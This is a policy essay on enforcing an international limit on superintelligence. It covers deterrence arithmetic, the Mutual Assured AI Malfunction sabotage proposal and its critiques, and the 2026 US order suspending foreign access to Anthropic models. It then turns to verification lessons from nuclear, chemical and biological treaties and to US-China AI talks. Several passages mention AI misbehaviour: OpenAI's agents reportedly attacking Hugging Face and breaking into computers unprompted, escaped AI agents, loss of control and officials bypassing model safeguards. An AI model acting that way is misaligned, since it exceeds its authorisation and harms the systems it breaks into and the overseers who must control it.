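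The formula also assumes that a violator gains nothing once it is caught, but a government under sanctions can continue its project. If enforcers catch 83% of violators but stop only half of those they catch, a violator has a 58% chance of success. If success brings a gain of 10 and being caught brings a loss of 5, the violator gains 1.7 on average. It would lose 2.5 on average if enforcers stopped every project they found. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the violator suffer for it. Sanctions mostly punish, although cutting off the supply of chips can do both.

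Leaders who fear superintelligence are easier to deter. Suppose a leader values success at 10 but sees a 20% chance of losing control of the AI, an outcome the leader values at −30. The project is then worth 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), and a 29% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore deter more violations than improving the satellites, though it wouldn't deter a leader whose scientists claimed to have solved the control problem.

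### Whether the response comes in time

Enforcers also have to act before the violator finishes training, because a trained model is easy to copy and hide. Suppose intelligence agencies take 30 days to notice a forbidden run, the suspect takes five days to answer, and the council, inspectors and national leaders take another ten to decide what to do. The table compares those 45 days with the time a violator would need to train a dangerous system, if training took 10^26 FLOP and the chips were as efficient as Scher and colleagues assume.

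| H100s in use | Time to finish | Time left after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | None |
| 100,000 | 12 days | None |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 71 days |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Nearly 3 years |

The sites that are easiest to find would also finish training first. There would be time to sabotage a site with 10,000 chips, but probably not for sanctions to work. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 16, that site would finish in about a week.

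The thirty-day estimate may be too long for a registered data centre, where inspectors would quickly notice a violation or raise the alarm if guards expelled them, and too short for a hidden one. In July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A government could also break the limit openly by expelling the inspectors and using its registered chips. With 100,000 of them, it could do this in 12 days, so other countries would have to skip the slower steps, as the draft allows in an emergency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. One compromise would be to limit the number of chips at each site, or to link groups of them only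 by slow cables, so that a violator would first have to move or rewire them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Even without a treaty, rivals could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim could destroy them in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies mainly on states attacking a dangerous AI project before anyone can finish it, rather than on retaliation.

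They would start with covert attacks, such as corrupting a training run, and give the rival a chance to back down. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by two of the researchers behind MIRI's draft, suggests that the threat alone might make governments restrain their own developers.

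The main signal for an attack would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is the most likely way for one country to leap ahead of the others. Rivals would feel threatened whether that country controlled the resulting AI or lost control of it.

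"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage would be stabilising because AI projects are easy to damage. Data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of chips depends on a few vulnerable companies. A government that expected rivals to wreck its project would have less reason to start one and more reason to negotiate inspections. Under the paper's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would keep the threat credible by explaining in advance what they would attack and by not protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a provocation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for a similar reason.

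### Criticisms of MAIM

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the signal for an attack is too unclear. AI is taking over research gradually, as it has at Anthropic, so there may be no obvious moment to strike. A foreign government would also need spies to learn how far this had gone. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't make a believable threat about something it can't yet observe.

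Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a government can easily refrain from destroying another country's power grid, whereas AI companies profit from every small step towards automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most forecasts give rivals months or years to react after a recursion begins, but nobody has yet seen one.

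A second criticism is that sabotage might only delay a project. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Losing 11% of 100,000 chips would stretch a 12-day training run to 13 days. Even if attackers destroyed 90% of the chips, the remaining ones could finish in about four months. Developers who discovered corrupted training could return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The essay's writer has taken part in several AI war games and has not seen sabotage or even air strikes halt development in any of them.

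Developers could make an attack harder by spreading their chips over many sites or building stronger defences. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that neither the US nor China could credibly threaten such an attack without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would take a lot of time and money, and would reveal the owner's intentions.

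The argument about cost is stronger than the argument about halting a determined rival. MAIM has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which Stuxnet damaged in 2010. Israel and the United States were still bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so the earlier sabotage had at best gained time. Delay is useful if diplomats can use it to negotiate a lasting limit.

The risk of escalation follows partly from the deterrence formula. Other RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or rivals destroy it. The penalty *S* is then little more than the money already spent. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 1, the chance of stopping a violator would have to exceed 99% to deter it. If the chance were lower, states would have to threaten something besides AI that the violator values, and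 MIRI's essay warns that such threats would greatly increase the risk of war.

A government might also attack because its spies overestimated a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race for superintelligence, and that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named the strategy. They think agreed steps and regular talks would be safer than improvised attacks.

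Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the US and China are probably only months apart. Wildeford sets out their criticisms in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If they are right about the lead, governments would have less reason to cheat and less reason to risk a war over someone else's cheating.

MIRI's essay recommends moving the line that triggers a response to something visible much earlier, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. A computing limit does roughly that. An earlier line would give rivals more time and clearer evidence, but they would have to threaten force over projects that might be harmless.

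### How the US cut off access to two AI models

Governments can act quickly against a company on their own territory. Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

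Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to ensure compliance. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. An AP report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), calls it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

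According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the order blocking access gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

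Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Anthropic then planned to bring Fable back gradually and had clearance to release Mythos to American organisations.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and chose to obey. If it had published the model files, no government could have recalled them in an evening. The order also left the files intact and didn't forbid Anthropic to train another model, so it restricted the use of AI rather than its development. Officials knew exactly which company to contact and did not have to contend with a foreign army. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a state could stop a secret project or a hostile government.

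The order restricting Fable is evidence of the harm that acting fast can do. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access because of an order whose wording covered only foreigners, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the order was a response to something close to a false alarm. Much less is publicly known about the government's side.

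### A nuclear-armed violator

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for using sabotage and force against weapons programmes. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea tested one in 2006 and faced sanctions instead of air strikes.

Whether to attack a nuclear power over its AI project depends on the risk that the project causes a catastrophe and the risk that the attack starts a nuclear war, and nobody can measure either well. Suppose leaders believe that a rival's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that bombing it would halve that chance. If the attack also carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, the total risk falls to about 15%. If the risk of war is 15%, the total rises to about 24%, and the leaders would do better to hold back. A violator who expected them to hold back could ignore the threat of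 attack.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war because the victim may not know who did it, or may prefer not to say. It could gain time, but the victim would probably respond in kind, and both countries might then continue developing AI more slowly and with less trust. The United States could also answer a Chinese violation by resuming its own training. The threat is credible, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

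Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install off-switches in each other's large groups of chips before any dispute. Using one would be less provocative than firing a missile. The switches would not work on hidden chips, and each country would worry that the other might use them during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

### A hold-out that makes its own chips

Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment works best against a country that has to import them. China is the clearest example of a country that may not have to.

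Suppose a hold-out makes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s a year. After six months it has 100,000 chips and can perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, whatever other countries refuse to sell it. If a ban on spare parts and new machines halved its production, it would need a year to make that many chips. Sanctions could therefore delay such a country, and they would be more effective if other states imposed them before it had built up a large stock of chips.

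Sabotaging chip factories could gain more time than sabotaging data centres, because the factories are harder to replace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists attacks on the chip supply chain among the most extreme forms of sabotage. An attack would not remove chips already delivered, so it would have to come early, when the hold-out might only have made chips that also had harmless uses. Other governments would find it hard to justify bombing a factory because its owner broke a rule it had never accepted.

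### Groups without a state

States can't impose trade sanctions on a private group, but they also don't have to fear missiles from it. Once the police in a cooperative country know where the group is, they can seize its computers within hours. If the country is unwilling or unable to act, other states could send in their own forces under Article XII, but they would be violating the territory of a government that might only have failed to notice the group.

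Deterrence works less well on a group that believes in its cause. If its members value success at 1,000 and a prison sentence at −5, the police would have to catch more than 99.5% of such groups for the expected loss to outweigh the expected gain. The 20-year sentences in the American bill would deter some people who want money or a career, but few who expect to transform the world. To stop the rest, governments would have to rely on preventing them from getting large numbers of chips.

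A group with a stolen model would not need to train anything large. Under MIRI's draft, it could run the model on 16 unregistered chips. Cutting off a company's customers, as the US government did in June, would not affect the stolen copy. Even if the police arrested every member of the group, they might not know whether one had sent a copy abroad.

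## Getting states to agree and to stay in

A government that joins a limit on AI gives up its own chance of getting ahead and relies on its rivals to do the same. Whether it sees that as a good bargain depends largely on what it expects to happen to the winner of the race.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10. If only one country races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average. If both hold back, each keeps the benefits of existing AI, worth 4. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

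| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | −10, 10 |
| US races | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by racing and only 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 0. Each would have gotten 4 if both had held back.

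If both countries, like the leader in the earlier deterrence example, see a 20% chance of losing control of the AI and value that outcome at −30, the average payoff from racing alone falls from 10 to 2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | −14, 2 |
| US races | 2, −14 | −6, −6 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, because 4 is better than 2. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because a country that holds back alone faces the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but chase hares if they doubt one another.

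With these values, the first game turns into the second once leaders put the risk of losing control above 15%. If they expect the winner to gain 20 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 32%. They also have to believe that their own project carries this risk, because leaders who think only the other country's engineers would be careless are still in the first game.

Both governments need to hold these beliefs. If American leaders put the risk at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China expects to gain 8 by racing alone and will race whatever the United States does. American leaders who know this will race too, even though they think the race is very dangerous.

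Even if both countries are afraid enough, each needs to be more than 80% confident that the other will hold back. If a betrayed country found out soon enough to limit its loss to −8 instead of −14, 50% confidence would be enough. Inspections can therefore help by giving early warning, even when they can't prevent cheating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reasoning is much like that in the first game. President Xi's calls to keep AI under human control sound more like the second game, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, because in both games a country gains by persuading its rival to hold back.

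### What inspections give away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, the inspected state becomes easier to attack. When any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

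They found evidence of this trade-off in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because full openness would have shown its enemies how weak it was and where to strike.

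Suppose an agreement is worth 10 more to a country than a race, as in the second table, and the country would lose 50 in a successful attack. It can then accept inspections that raise the chance of such an attack by up to 20 percentage points. A deal is possible if the mildest inspections that would catch most violations raise that chance by 10 points, but if they raise it by 30, the country will refuse, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

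The location of a large data centre is its least sensitive detail, since satellite images can already show the power lines. Inspectors would also learn how the cooling works, where the backup generators are and how the network is laid out. Those details would help a government planning sabotage, and any access to the code running there would help one that was behind in AI development.

The number of chips can be sensitive too. If rivals believe a country has 600,000 chips, it may not want to reveal that it has only 300,000. China has a particular reason to be reluctant, because an honest register would help the United States tighten its export controls. Secrecy is also the main protection for a small reserve of chips, so an inspector who finds one could expose it to attack.

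Better technology can make a deal easier by giving inspectors the information they need without revealing the rest. The superpowers were able to limit missile launchers in 1972 largely because they could count each other's silos by satellite, without entering them. A sensor that measures a data centre's power use, or a proof of how much computing it has done, would do a similar job if it worked against a government determined to cheat. Until such tools are that reliable, inspectors would have to rely more on access to buildings, the kind of monitoring that reveals the most.

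### What earlier inspectors confirmed and missed

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear fuel at a research centre called Tuwaitha, and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraq was also building a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at undeclared sites and partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no routine right to inspect those places, and learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

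In 1997, the agency adopted a model for stronger agreements that let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. States have to accept it separately. An AI agreement that let inspectors into only registered data centres would repeat the earlier mistake.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to sponsor it but ran the largest biological weapons programme in history behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

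This record should reduce confidence in whistleblowers. If the programme employed about 30,000 people and produced one important defector in 15 years, the chance that any one person would defect in a given year was about 1 in 450,000. At that rate, a secret AI project with 100 members would have about a 0.02% chance of being exposed each year. If each member had a 2% chance of defecting each year, as in an earlier example, the project's chance of exposure would be 87%. Most countries are easier to leave than the Soviet Union was, so the true chance is probably between these two figures, and would be lowest in the most repressive countries.

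Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch violators and could expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. This is the worst case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the inspections would reveal too little to identify violations but still too much to be safe.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention achieved much more. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it by July 2023. But inspections missed weapons that states had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Also in 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. A few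 months later, someone used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in England, and the British government held Russia responsible.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

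The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START, which gave each side good evidence about the weapons the treaty covered. The treaty didn't count warheads in storage or most short-range weapons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections had worked well, but they weren't enough to preserve the treaty once relations collapsed.

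### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

Before a training run, AI looks most like nuclear weapons. A developer needs thousands of chips from a few factories, just as a bomb maker needs uranium or plutonium, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Once the model exists, AI looks most like biological weapons. A state can grow a stock of bacteria from a small sample in an ordinary laboratory, and a model's file is even easier to copy.

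Nuclear inspectors can discover old violations by wiping surfaces inside a building and looking for particles of enriched uranium, which can remain for years. Chips keep no such record of what they calculated last month. If inspectors weren't monitoring a data centre at the time, they have to rely on logs, which the owner may have forged.

Very few businesses need highly enriched uranium, whereas AI chips have millions of legitimate users. Private companies own most of the chips, so governments would have to open those companies' premises to inspectors. The timetable is also much shorter, since a safety margin for computing might last less than two years, while chemical weapons inspectors had 26 years to watch the destruction of declared stockpiles.

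Negotiators of earlier treaties also knew what they were trying to prevent, because governments had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities and gas kill soldiers. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody has seen what harm it could do, and leaders may reasonably disagree about which of the two payoff tables describes it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump visited China in May, Beijing confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

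Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, in which the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI throughout.

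They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The most important reported result was an agreement that humans must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. Bessent told CNBC about the agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

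| Matter | Basis for saying the two sides agree |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements from both governments in September |
| A channel for incidents | Written statements from both governments in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The White House's statement |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview |
| "Reasonable rules" for AI | Trump's television interview |
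| A limit on how powerful AI may become | None |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. On the same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work on reasonable safety rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. These statements could be compatible if he wants a few rules agreed by two leaders, with no international body. MIRI's draft would need an inspectorate with access to American companies, which is hard to reconcile with what he told the summit.

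Xi has asked for more than Trump. In the summer he called for laws, technological monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response, and in Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate to keep AI under human control. None of these statements commits China to slowing down, which would mean accepting second place while its chips are, by Bessent's estimate, many years behind.

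Some Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips, released three days before the Shenzhen meeting, probably seemed to them to confirm this. But Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

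Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the clearest case for having the line. If AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese computers on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the American government would need a fast way to assure China that it wasn't attacking.

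A crisis communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it. Their armed forces held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November this year.

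Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident of the American lead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The next opportunity to talk is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The agenda includes new technologies, but cutting regulation is also a main theme, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

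### Company promises and the United Nations

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on what the companies may build.

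The accord is still somewhat relevant to a treaty, because a government can't promise other countries that its companies will stay below a limit unless it can make them comply. Outside auditors would be a start. But China has no way to check the auditors' work, and a company can leave the accord without breaking any law.

The United Nations has so far provided forums for discussing AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI. The panel can assess evidence, but it has no inspectors and its mandate excludes military AI. The Security Council could in principle order inspections, as it did in Iraq, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

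### What the public wants

American polls show strong support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. AP's figure of 64% who thought AI was developing "too fast" came from a simpler question that didn't include a trade-off.

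Surveys for campaign groups asked about superintelligence more directly. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept a temporary one. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI.

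People might have answered differently if any of these questions had mentioned foreign inspectors, restrictions on research or what to do if China refused to stop. Still, the answers suggest that an American president could sign an agreement limiting AI without losing the support of most of the public.

People in China seem to view AI more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos conducts the survey online, so its Chinese sample is wealthier and more urban than the population as a whole. The question was also about everyday products, so the answers are little evidence of what people in China think of superintelligence.

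### Working up to a limit

Since no government is ready to accept a limit, supporters could start with steps that reveal less and build towards one.

| Stage | What each side does | What it would learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Reports serious accidents and escaped AI agents | Whether an attack was deliberate | Governments report late or not at all |
| Declarations | Lists large data centres and training runs | Whether the lists match satellite images and sales records | Small and military sites stay off the list |
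| Trial inspections | Tests sensors and procedures at a few volunteer sites | Which methods work and how much they reveal | Hosts choose sites with nothing to hide |
| Limits | Stays below a computing threshold and accepts full inspections | Whether the other side complies | A violator trains a model before anyone responds |

The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to limiting nuclear tests. In 1974, they agreed to ban underground explosions larger than 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty took effect two years later with stronger verification. In a comparable experiment for AI, Chinese and American engineers would install power sensors at one data centre in each country and then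 try to fool the sensors.

Trial inspections could also build the trust that the second game requires. Suppose American leaders think there is a 50% chance that China is keeping its side of an agreement, and each inspection would catch 70% of violations. One clean inspection raises their confidence to 77%, and a second raises it to 92%, above the 80% they need. But the second inspection should test something different, because a government that can hide a violation from one inspection can probably hide it from another like it.

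The drawback is that these stages take time. Working verification of nuclear tests took 16 years to develop. Even if all the preparation for an AI limit took only three years, better methods could by then have greatly reduced the computation needed for a dangerous system. The reduction would be 27-fold at a rate of three times a year, the lowest common estimate, or about 4,000-fold at 16 times a year. Governments could reduce this danger by running the first three stages at once. They could also agree in advance on an emergency limit that would take effect if either side reported a particular kind of incident.

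Staged agreements can also give false comfort. Leaders might point to the hotline as proof that they had dealt with the problem, or use years of talks about inspections as cover to keep racing. A fixed date for each stage would make either tactic harder to hide.

### Staying in

A government can sign sincerely and change its mind later. Arms treaties usually let members leave after a notice period, which is three months under both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START. A large data centre could finish a dangerous training run in less than two weeks, well within that period. An AI agreement would therefore have to require a departing member to keep its chips under inspection during the notice period, or to disconnect them from one another first. Disconnection would be easier to insist on if the equipment made it simple.

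In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can end it just as easily. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after his party lost both chambers of Congress. Many in the new majorities want stricter rules for AI than he does, so a limit on AI might be one of the few agreements with China that they would help him keep.

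Members would have more reason to stay if they received benefits every year. MIRI's draft offers access to chips and existing AI, which a country would lose by leaving. Regular inspections are also a benefit, because a country that leaves can no longer see what its rivals are doing. These incentives are weakest for a country that makes its own chips and thinks it is about to win the AI race.

### What middle powers could do

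Countries without leading AI companies can still affect what the United States and China do. The Netherlands makes the machines that advanced chip factories need, Japan supplies many of the materials, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Together, the three countries could refuse to supply factories that did not report how many AI chips they made. They would lose sales and might face American or Chinese retaliation, so each would want the others to move first.

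They could also prepare the verification before the great powers agree to use it. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. The group ran trials for two decades, and its work became the basis of the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty has not taken effect because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but the network operates and has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

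A group of middle powers could open their AI data centres to one another's inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute already has experience of testing models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". Such inspections would show how often sensors raise false alarms and how much they reveal, but would show less about how to catch cheating by a government with a large intelligence service.

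Middle powers do not naturally act as a bloc, however. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in poorer parts of the world, and many states depend on American chips. For a country in either position, signing a limit would mean giving up AI help it has only just been offered. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and could use it to ask what those countries would want in return for signing.
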